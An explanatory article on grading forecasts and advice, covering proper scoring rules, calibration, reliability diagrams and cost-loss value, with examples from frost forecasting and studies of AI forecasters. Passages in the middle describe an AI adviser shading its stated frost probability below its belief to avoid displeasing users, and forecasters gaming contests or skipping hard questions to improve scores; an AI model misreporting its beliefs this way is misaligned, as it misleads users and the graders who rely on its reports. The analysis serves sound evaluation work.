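Plotted against its belief *p*, an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is an arch, *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at either end. If the forecaster always says 70%, whatever it believes, its expected penalty is a straight line that touches the arch at 70% and lies above it everywhere else. Every proper rule has an arch and tangent lines like these, as Leonard Savage described in 1971. Any smooth arch can be turned into a proper rule by taking its tangent lines as the penalties, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

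In a 2007 paper, Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's result rigorous and extended it from lists of categories to any outcome, including quantities such as temperature. Proper scores are now routine in forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### Sums of money, dates and ranges

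Much advice concerns quantities rather than yes-or-no events. The grower might ask how much an irrigation pump repair will cost and how long it will take. A good answer gives a range of possibilities with a probability for each.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) turns such a forecast into many yes-or-no questions. Will the bill be $1,000 or less? $1,001 or less? The forecast implies a probability for each question, and the CRPS adds up the Brier penalties over every possible amount:

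CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the bill will be *x* or less, and *y* is the actual bill. The term 1{*y* ≤ *x*} equals 1 if the bill was *x* or less, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an adviser gives equal chances to a bill of $1,000 and a bill of $3,000, and the bill is $3,000. For every amount between the two, the adviser gave a 50% chance that the bill would be no higher than that amount, but it was higher. The penalty at each amount is 0.5² = 0.25, which adds up to $500 over the $2,000 range. An adviser that predicted $2,000 with certainty would get a penalty of $1,000, the size of its error.

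So for a flat prediction, the CRPS is the absolute error, the same rule that failed on probabilities. It works here because absolute error rewards stating the median, the amount that the bill is equally likely to be above or below. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, the median outcome is that it happens, which is why absolute error pushed the adviser to 100%. Squared error rewards stating the mean, which is 0.7 for this event if happening counts as 1 and not happening as 0. A grader who asks for a single figure should therefore say whether it should be the mean or the median, because a small chance of a huge repair bill can put the mean far above the median.

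Advisers often give only a range, such as "10 to 20 days, with 80% confidence". The interval score handles these. For an 80% range from *l* to *u*, with a 10% chance of missing on each side, the penalty is

(*u* − *l*) + 10 × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

For other confidence levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the chance of falling outside the range. If the repair takes 15 days, the range of 10 to 20 scores 10. If it takes 24 days, the score is 10 + 10 × 4 = 50. Moving the upper end out by one day always adds 1 to the score for width, but it lowers the expected penalty for a miss by about 10 times the chance that the repair takes longer than that. The move stops helping when that chance falls to 10%, so advisers can expect their best score if they set the upper end where they believe the chance is 10%. For dates, the grader can count the days from when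 the adviser gave the forecast.

Checking only how often ranges contain the outcome is not enough to identify the best forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for producing 95% ranges. All three methods contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges, 3.79 units wide on average, had a worse interval score than the correct method, whose ranges averaged 4.00. Its average width was lower because it gave very narrow ranges when the outcome was most uncertain.

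No score can reward every kind of honest answer. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, proved that no score can reliably get a forecaster to report the shortest range with a given chance of containing the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proof of another limitation, that two forecasts can have almost the same expected score but differ greatly in how they treat the most extreme values. A good average score on investment advice therefore gives little assurance that the advice reflects the risk of ruin accurately.

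### When honesty stops paying

A proper score rewards honesty on average, but not every night. If an adviser believes frost is 70% likely but says 100%, it will still score better on seven nights out of ten than if it had said 70%, because its penalty is 0 instead of 0.09 when frost comes. It does worse on average only because its penalty on the other three nights is 1 instead of 0.49.

When only the top scorer in a contest wins, a forecaster can sometimes improve her chance of winning by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises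 her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results openly used this kind of strategy. He modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone decide the winner. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

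Public rankings of AI systems create a similar incentive. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025, with the presidential election a toss-up. A system that assumed one candidate would win, and answered every other question accordingly, would have an even chance of an excellent score. A well-calibrated system would be much less likely to come first. Even if nobody plans it, an overconfident system that gets lucky may well come first when enough systems compete on related questions.

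Proper scoring also doesn't stop forecasters from improving their scores by choosing which questions to answer. If B had answered only on the 60 quiet nights, its Brier score would have been 0.05, less than half of A's score for the whole season. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) accordingly compares two language models only on questions that both answered.

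That makes the comparison fair, but an adviser could still skip hard questions. A grader can discourage this by filling in a default forecast for each skipped night. With a default of 20%, B's season score would be 0.148, worse than the 0.125 it earned by answering every time. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, an adviser whose belief differs from the default can always expect to get a better score by answering.

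The proof also assumes that the forecaster optimises only its score and that the forecast does not influence the event. AI advisers often have to please users as well. Suppose users dislike warnings, and their displeasure adds 0.2*q* to the Brier penalty when the adviser states a frost probability of *q*. The Brier score is still proper, but the adviser now minimises the expected total, which is smallest when *q* is 0.1 below the probability it believes. An adviser that believes the chance of frost is 30% therefore does best by saying 20%.

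People have other motives too. Someone who dislikes risk might report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because at 50% the Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) notes that theorists who propose ways to recover people's true beliefs stress that these methods need strong assumptions.

### Getting a probability from advice in words

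Most AI advice contains no probability. The most direct remedy is for the developer to instruct the model to end its answer with a probability for a precisely defined event, such as a reading of 0°C or less in the lower orchard before sunrise. The user then sees the same number that the grader will score.

There are two common ways to get a probability from a language model without asking it for one. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so a developer with access to them can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". The developer can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both numbers can mislead. A model that puts the chance of frost at 70% might sensibly answer "yes" every time, which would look like certainty. And if the user read only "you'll probably be fine", a hidden figure of 30% is a poor test of the advice, even if it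 may be a good test of the model.

When advice exists only in words, the grader has to translate phrases into numbers. Suppose an adviser said "frost is likely" on twenty nights. On ten of them it would have said 60%, and frost came on six. On the other ten it would have said 90%, and frost came on nine. Those numbers would have had a Brier score of 0.165. If the grader reads "likely" as 75%, the score is 0.1875, and if the grader reads it as 65%, the score is 0.1975. The increase from 0.165 to 0.1875 comes from the adviser's failure to distinguish the two kinds of night, which is a real fault in the advice. The further increase to 0.1975 comes entirely from the grader's choice of number.

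An agreed list of what each word means would help. If the adviser knows that "likely" counts as 75% and "unlikely" as 25%, the Brier score rewards it for using the word closest to its belief. Without such a list, the adviser can't know which word is best, and the score is no longer a fair test of honesty. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, similarly argue that people in experiments can't be expected to give the best response unless they know how researchers will score it. A grader without an agreed list should at least translate the words into probabilities before learning the outcomes, so as not to read "likely" as 90% after a frost and 60% after a mild night.

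Weather services are cautious about such translations. For worded outlooks, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of specialists, lists methods for yes-or-no and multi-category forecasts as suitable, but does not list methods for probability forecasts. Yes-or-no grading discards even more detail. If an adviser recommends protection whenever the chance of frost is above 25%, a grader who reads "Protect the trees tonight" can't tell whether the adviser's estimate was 26% or 99%.

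## What do base rates and reliability diagrams reveal that a score hides?

Grading advice as simply right or wrong is most misleading when the event is rare. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
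| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, with 51 errors compared to Finley's 95.

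Yet Finley could clearly tell when tornadoes were more likely. The base rate was 1.8%, but tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his all-clears. The percentage of correct forecasts hides this because it counts a false alarm and a missed tornado equally, and there were 54 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to miss a tornado.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a better measure that November. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm:

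28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

A perfect forecaster scores 1 on this measure, and one who always gives the same answer scores 0, whichever answer it is. Peirce reasoned that Finley had done as well as if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had made the rest.

When events are rare, Peirce's score depends almost entirely on the hits, a weakness that CAWCR's guide also mentions. If Finley had issued 500 more warnings and caught ten more tornadoes, his score would have risen slightly, even though 490 of those warnings would have been false. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much disruption a warning causes and how much harm it prevents. Finley also thought that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

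### Skill compared with what?

A skill score is the share of a reference forecast's error that a forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ reference forecast's error).

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that only matches the reference forecast, and negative for one that does worse. If the reference is "never a tornado" and the error is the number of wrong forecasts, Finley made 95 errors and the reference made 51, so his skill is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86.

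For the orchard, the obvious reference is the base rate. A forecast of 20% every night would have had a Brier score of 0.16. Relative to that, Adviser A's score of 0.1075 gives a skill of 0.33, and B's score of 0.125 gives 0.22. But nobody knew in advance that frost would come on exactly 20 nights, so a fairer reference would use the frequency from earlier years. If that had been 10%, the reference would have scored 0.17 and A's skill would have been 0.37.

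Another reference forecast is that nothing will change, which meteorologists call persistence. Suppose the 20 frosts came in four cold spells of five nights each. A grower who used only last night's thermometer reading, and expected each night to repeat the last, would be wrong eight times in the season, when a spell began or ended. That gives a Brier score of 0.08, which is better than either adviser's. Against this reference, A's skill falls to −0.34.

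The hardest reference to beat is usually the current expert consensus, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to search for evidence and forecast 265 questions from the market Polymarket. Its average Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, and three other models from leading companies did worse. But saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those priced below 10% or above 90%. The models also could not see the market price. When they were shown it, their scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, and none reliably beat the market.

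The same choice affects claims that AI has caught up with people. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that AI systems were probably level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, similarly found that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But according to *The copier line*, a forum post about ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown. These results are compatible because an AI system can match the best people while both do worse than someone who copies the price.

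For advice, the most useful reference is the best forecast the user could have had without the adviser. An adviser that only matches the betting market on an election adds nothing, because anyone can look up the market price. But no one runs a betting market on the temperature in a grower's orchard, so an adviser that was only as accurate as such a market could still help the grower a great deal.

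Dividing by the reference's error also means the skill score is not strictly proper, because that error depends on the outcomes too, although the incentive to misreport becomes small when there are many forecasts. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) avoid this problem by subtracting the AI agent's Brier score from the market's. The agent cannot change the market's score, so honest probabilities still give it the best expected result.

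### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into parts that show what the forecaster is doing wrong, which a skill score still doesn't show.

Start by grouping the nights on which the adviser stated the same probability. In group *k*, call that probability *p*ₖ, and let *o*ₖ be the fraction of nights with frost. The average penalty in the group is

(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

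One term comes from stating the wrong number and the other from the uncertainty of the outcome, as in the expected penalty of a single forecast.

Now average over all the groups, giving each a weight *w*ₖ equal to its share of the nights, and write *b* for the base rate. The group frequencies average out to *b*, so the average of *o*ₖ² is *b*² plus the average of (*o*ₖ − *b*)². Substituting this into the second term gives

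Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first sum is miscalibration, the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The second is discrimination, which is large when the groups' frequencies are far from the base rate. It has a minus sign because it lowers the penalty. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate, and no forecaster can affect it. Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

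For the orchard, uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The other terms are:

| Nights | Frost frequency | A's miscalibration | B's miscalibration | Discrimination (A and B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 0 | 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015 | 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135 |
| 30 | 30% | 0 | 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.0120 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 |
| 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.0040 | 0.1 × 0.60² = 0.0360 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.0175 | 0.0525 |

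A's score is 0.16 − 0.0525 = 0.1075, and B's is higher by its miscalibration of 0.0175. So B separates dangerous nights from safe ones exactly as well as A does, and only its probabilities are wrong. A grower who noticed this could turn B's forecasts into A's by reading 0% as 5%, 10% as 30% and 100% as 80%.

In an extreme case, a third adviser might give a 40% chance of frost on every night when frost comes and 30% on every other night. Its Brier score would be 0.144, the worst of the three, but its discrimination would be perfect. A grower who learned to read 40% as "frost" and 30% as "no frost" would be right every night.

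*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from the summer of 2016. The European weather centre's system, one of the best in the world, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating that summer's frequency of rain. Yet the system had more discrimination (0.044) than a simple forecast based on past rainfall (0.032), which had a better Brier score of 0.234. Without its miscalibration of 0.066, the European system would have scored 0.200, better than the uncorrected scores of all four methods compared. This corrected score is optimistic because the forecasts were corrected and scored using the same days.

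Relabelling an adviser's stated probabilities works only if its errors follow the same pattern as before. A developer can replace the model behind an AI adviser at any time, and a table that corrected the old model's 10% to 30% may make the new model's probabilities less accurate.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows miscalibration group by group. The horizontal axis is the stated probability and the vertical axis is the observed frequency. To draw one, group the forecasts by stated probability and plot one point for each group, ideally with the number of forecasts written beside it. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A's points are at (5%, 5%), (30%, 30%) and (80%, 80%). B's are elsewhere:

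| B's stated probability | Observed frequency of frost | Nights | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 60 | Slightly above the diagonal |
| 10% | 30% | 30 | Well above the diagonal |
| 100% | 80% | 10 | Well below the diagonal |

A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than the adviser predicted, and a point below means it happened less often. B's line is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is the usual pattern for an overconfident forecaster. An overcautious forecaster, who stays too close to the base rate, produces a line steeper than the diagonal.

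A horizontal line at the base rate, here 20%, helps show which groups of forecasts improve the skill score. A group improves it only if its point is vertically closer to the diagonal than to this line. B's middle point is 20 percentage points from the diagonal and 10 from the base-rate line, so that group doesn't improve the score. B's overall skill of 0.22 hides the fact that the grower would have done better on those 30 nights with a flat 20% forecast than with B's forecasts.

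AI researchers often reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error, which is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts. B's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11, and A's is 0. The expected calibration error is easier to interpret than Murphy's squared term, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

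### Bins and small samples

B used only three different probabilities. Most AI forecasters use dozens, so whoever draws the diagram has to group nearby values into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The choice of bins can greatly change the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for one of the forecasting methods at Niamey with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and got three very different curves from the same 86 forecasts. The ten-bin curve had a tall spike near 25% that came from a bin with few forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares three language models, reports a similar spike in Claude's curve between 50% and 60%. Only three questions fell in that bin, and all three happened to resolve yes.

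Even with sensible bins, points on the diagram vary by chance. If an adviser's 80% is exactly right, exactly eight frosts will occur in ten such nights only 30% of the time, and six or fewer will occur 12% of the time. A point at 60% would therefore look bad but be weak evidence against the adviser. B's middle point is harder to attribute to chance. If the chance of frost really had been 10% on each of those 30 nights, and the nights were independent, nine or more frosts would occur in only about one season in 500.

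Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that determines the bins from the data. It assumes that events should not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. CORP sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each distinct value in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher event frequency than the next one up, it merges the two, repeating until the frequencies no longer fall from one bin to the next.

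Suppose an adviser gives six forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the events happen in the second, fifth and sixth cases. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 20% forecast has a higher frequency than the 30% forecast, so the method merges them into a bin with a frequency of ½. This is still higher than the 0 for the 40% forecast, so the method adds that forecast to the bin, and the bin's frequency falls to ⅓. The frequencies are now 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1, and the merging stops because they no longer decrease at any point. Anyone who applies the method to the same data will get the same diagram.

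CORP also splits the score, and it works for any proper scoring rule. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the merged frequencies replace the original forecasts. Discrimination is how much better those frequencies score than the base rate. Neither can be negative. In the orchard example, frost becomes more frequent as the stated probability rises, so CORP gives the same results as Murphy's split.

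The method adds a band around the diagonal to show how far luck alone could move the curve. A computer repeatedly simulates outcomes as if every stated probability were correct, and the band contains 90% of the resulting curves at each point. This assumes that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable, but frosts that come in cold spells are neither. The assumption that frequencies rise with the forecasts can also fail. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of ways to correct probabilities, notes that this kind of merging gives second-best results when the true curve goes down somewhere. That could happen if an AI adviser stated its highest probabilities for questions it had misread.

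### The economists' version

Economists had a similar test before Murphy published his split. In 1969 Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz suggested fitting a straight line to outcomes and forecasts:

outcome = *α* + *β* × forecast + error.

Forecasts with no systematic error have *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, which is the diagonal of the reliability diagram. If *β* is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme. If *β* is 1 but *α* is $500, the forecasts of repair bills are too low by $500 on average, whether the job is large or small.

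The method is meant for quantities, but it also works for probabilities when the outcome is coded 0 or 1. For adviser A, the line has *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. For B, it has *α* = 0.105 and *β* = 0.73, which correctly shows that B is too extreme. But when B says 10%, the line implies an 18% chance of frost, while the observed frequency was 30%, because a straight line can't fit the bend in B's three points. Forecasts can even pass the test, with *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, when they are too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends.

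The line needs far fewer cases than a diagram, so it is a good first check when an adviser has given only a few dozen estimates. With more data, a curve is better. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends CORP's diagrams from probabilities to forecasts of quantities, including means and medians.

### Calibrated and still no help

If frost occurs on 20% of nights, an adviser that says "20%" every night is perfectly calibrated. Its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and its calibration error is 0. Its discrimination and skill are also 0. A new grower might be glad to learn the base rate once, but the forecast will never help them decide which nights to protect the trees.

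Calibration error can't show which of two advisers is more useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of measuring how confident a language model is in its answers. Their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, but agreement among the model's answers had more than twice the discrimination of the confidence it stated in words. The three measures did not all cover the same questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

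An adviser can also appear calibrated because errors in different groups cancel out. Suppose an adviser gives a 30% chance of frost on 50 nights in the lower orchard, where frost comes on 25 of them, and on 50 nights in the upper orchard, where it comes on five. Frost comes on 30 of the 100 nights overall, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram. But the forecast is far too low for the lower orchard and far too high for the upper one.

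An overall average can hide large differences, as Finley's results show. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings overall, but 6 of 43 in March and 11 of 25 in April. When Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters in the spring of 2026, the bots were slightly behind overall, by 1.25 points per question. They were behind by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and ahead by 3.47 on numerical ones, though with only 21 numerical questions this lead may be luck. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts matched the outcomes well overall, but were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

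Pooling can also make an adviser look skilled when it isn't. Suppose frost comes on 40% of nights in the lower orchard and never in the upper one. An adviser that always forecasts 40% for the lower orchard and 0% for the upper one doesn't distinguish one night from another within either orchard. With equal numbers of nights in each, its Brier score is 0.12. Its skill is 0.25 when measured against the pooled base rate of 20%, which scores 0.16, but 0 when measured against each orchard's own base rate.

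The remedy is to grade each group separately against its own base rate, as long as the groups are large enough. For an AI adviser, the groups might be topics, types of user or forecast horizons. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who divides the data in enough ways will eventually find a group that looks miscalibrated. Grading before all the outcomes are in can also distort the diagram.

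### How well calibrated are AI forecasters now?

Turtel and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 965 questions about news events. The answer was yes for 28.5% of them. The model's expected calibration error was 0.110, about the same as adviser B's. Its Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.204 for stating the base rate every time, so its skill was about 0.09. After they trained it on the outcomes of other questions, its calibration error fell to between 0.043 and 0.095, depending on the scoring rule, and the best version's skill was about 0.19.

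Discrimination improved much less. It is measured here as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't. For the best version, this rose from 72% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Training seems to have improved the probabilities the model assigned more than its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Models can have a similar calibration error but much worse discrimination. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested whether 17 leading models could predict from a set of training data whether a model trained on it would misbehave. Their calibration errors were about 0.11 to 0.12, but they scored only 48% to 65% on the same measure of discrimination. These figures are only roughly comparable, because calibration error depends on the bins and the questions.

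The largest recent failure of calibration comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model then spent up to three weeks on the problems and solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. That is an impressive result, but far below its forecasts:

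| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, and Khaitan and colleagues point out that saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Saying the base rate of 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093, although nobody could have known that rate beforehand. Applying Murphy's split to the five rows gives a miscalibration of about 0.267 and a discrimination of only 0.010.

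Even so, the forecasts contained useful information. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-ranked conjectures and ignore the percentages. The last row contains only one problem, so it doesn't show that accuracy collapses at the highest confidence. CORP's rule would merge it with the row above, giving 3 solved out of 9.

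Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the problems. The model picked conjectures that it estimated it would probably solve, and selecting cases for their high estimates tends to favor overestimates. The study can't show how the model would have done on conjectures to which it gave a 20% chance of success.

Other systems err in the opposite direction. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. Their system corrects for this with Platt scaling, which it uses to move probabilities away from 50%. One simple version squares the odds, so that 60% becomes 69%. Squaring the odds in each row of the table above would have raised the average forecast for the 87 conjectures from about 62% to 69%, even further from the 10% that the model solved.

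## How can a recommendation that states no probability be scored?

If an adviser tells a grower only "Protect the trees tonight" or "Don't bother tonight", a grader can score it by adding up what following its advice cost the grower over a season. That total includes the money spent protecting the trees and the money lost to frost. The grader can't draw a reliability diagram, because that requires stated probabilities.

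### When protection pays

Meteorologists do this with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. Each time bad weather threatens, the user either pays for a precaution or risks a larger loss. For example, suppose frost would cost an unprotected grower $1,000, and protection costs $250 whether or not frost comes. Without protection, the grower's average loss is the probability of frost times $1,000, so protection is cheaper on average when that probability is above $250 ÷ $1,000 = 0.25.

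This figure is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If protection saved only $600 of the $1,000, the ratio would be 0.42, and a 30% chance of frost would no longer justify the expense.

Suppose both orchard advisers know the grower's costs and give only a recommendation. A recommends protection on the 40 nights when it puts the chance of frost at 30% or 80%. B recommends protection only on the 10 nights when it is certain of frost.

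| Strategy | Nights protected | Frosts on unprotected nights | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow A | 40 | 3 | $13,000 |
| Follow B | 10 | 12 | $14,500 |
| Never protect | 0 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Always protect | 100 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Perfect knowledge | 20 | 0 | $5,000 |

Someone who knew only the base rate would choose the cheaper of "always" and "never", here $20,000. Perfect knowledge would save $15,000 of that. Relative economic value is the share of this possible saving that the advice delivers:

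A: (20,000 − 13,000) ÷ 15,000 = 0.47

B: (20,000 − 14,500) ÷ 15,000 = 0.37

### Why counting correct calls favours the worse adviser

We can count a recommendation as right if the adviser recommended protecting and frost came, or recommended not protecting and no frost came. A was right on 74 nights and B on 86. Never protecting would have been right on 80, so by this count A was worse than no adviser.

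As with Finley's tornado forecasts, counting correct calls treats the two kinds of error as equal. A false alarm wastes $250. A missed frost costs $1,000 when protection would have cost $250, so it wastes $750. A's 23 false alarms and three missed frosts wasted $8,000, while B's two false alarms and 12 missed frosts wasted $9,500. The two errors are equally costly only when the cost-loss ratio is 0.5, so a grader who counts correct calls assumes that ratio for every user.

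scores' *Relative Economic Value (REV)*, a tutorial for forecast-checking software, gives a real example from a stretch of British motorway in the winter of 1995–96. Gritting the road cost £20,000 a night, and a frost on an ungritted road cost £160,000. The frost forecasts were right on 67 of 77 nights, while gritting every night would have been right on only 33. Yet following the forecasts cost £1.34 million, not much less than the £1.54 million for gritting every night. The four frosts that the forecasts missed made up almost half of the bill. The relative value of the forecasts was 0.23.

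CAWCR's guide says that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss is this expensive. An adviser that gives both a probability and a recommendation doesn't need to exaggerate, because it can say that the chance of frost is only 30% and still recommend protection.

### Different users, different best advisers

A is at least as good as B for every grower, whatever protection costs, because B sorts the nights into the same groups and puts worse numbers on them. An adviser that sorts the nights differently can be better for some growers and worse for others. Suppose Adviser C says 90% on ten nights, nine of which have frost, and 12% on the other 90, which have the remaining 11 frosts. The relative value of each adviser then depends on what protection costs:

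| Cost of protection | Cost-loss ratio | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| $80 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $250 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| $500 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A is good at picking out safe nights, which helps growers who would otherwise protect the trees every night. C is better at picking out nights when frost is almost certain, which helps growers who would otherwise never protect them. C also has the better Brier score (0.1056 against 0.1075), so choosing an adviser by that score would cost our grower $500 a season.

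The first row may be the most realistic. Richardson cites estimated ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for gritting roads. At a ratio of 0.04, even A's lowest forecast of 5% justifies protection, so A would recommend it every night, which the grower could do without an adviser. Following B would be worse than ignoring it, because B forecast 0% on three nights that had frost.

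A value curve plots relative value against the cost-loss ratio. For a fixed set of yes-or-no recommendations, the curve peaks where the ratio equals the base rate, and its height there is Peirce's score, which he devised for Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley's score of 0.523 was therefore the relative value of his warnings to users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.018, for whom that value was highest.

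The Brier skill score is also a kind of average value. If users' ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would equal the share of the total possible savings that users as a group got from the forecasts. But real ratios seem to be mostly low. Richardson describes five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred 2% of the time. The forecasts had a Brier skill of only 0.06, but their relative value was about 0.6 for users with suitably low ratios.

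*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposes a similar plot, called a Murphy diagram. It shows how much worse the user does than with perfect knowledge, as a fraction of the possible loss. At a ratio of *θ*, each false alarm adds *θ* and each miss adds 1 − *θ*. At *θ* = 0.25, A's average is (23 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.75) ÷ 100 = 0.08, or $80 a night. B's is 0.095 and C's is 0.085. The area under each curve is half the adviser's Brier score.

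If one adviser's curve is never above another's, that adviser does at least as well for every user and under every proper scoring rule. A's curve is never above B's. The curves for A and C cross at a ratio of about 0.27, so a grower choosing between them only needs to know whether their own ratio is above or below that.

Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram using artificial data, modelled on a public forecasting survey, in which ten forecasters each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster was best over a wide range of ratios, but four others were each the sole best at some other ratios. Comparisons using real data can be simpler. In forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters did better at every ratio than a statistical model based on interest rates, although only the differences at low ratios were clearly more than chance.

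### Scoring the action itself

The same approach works for any recommendation whose results have a value. Write *a* for the recommended action, *b* for a named alternative, *y* for what happened and *u* for the value to the user. The score is

*u*(*a*, *y*) − *u*(*b*, *y*).

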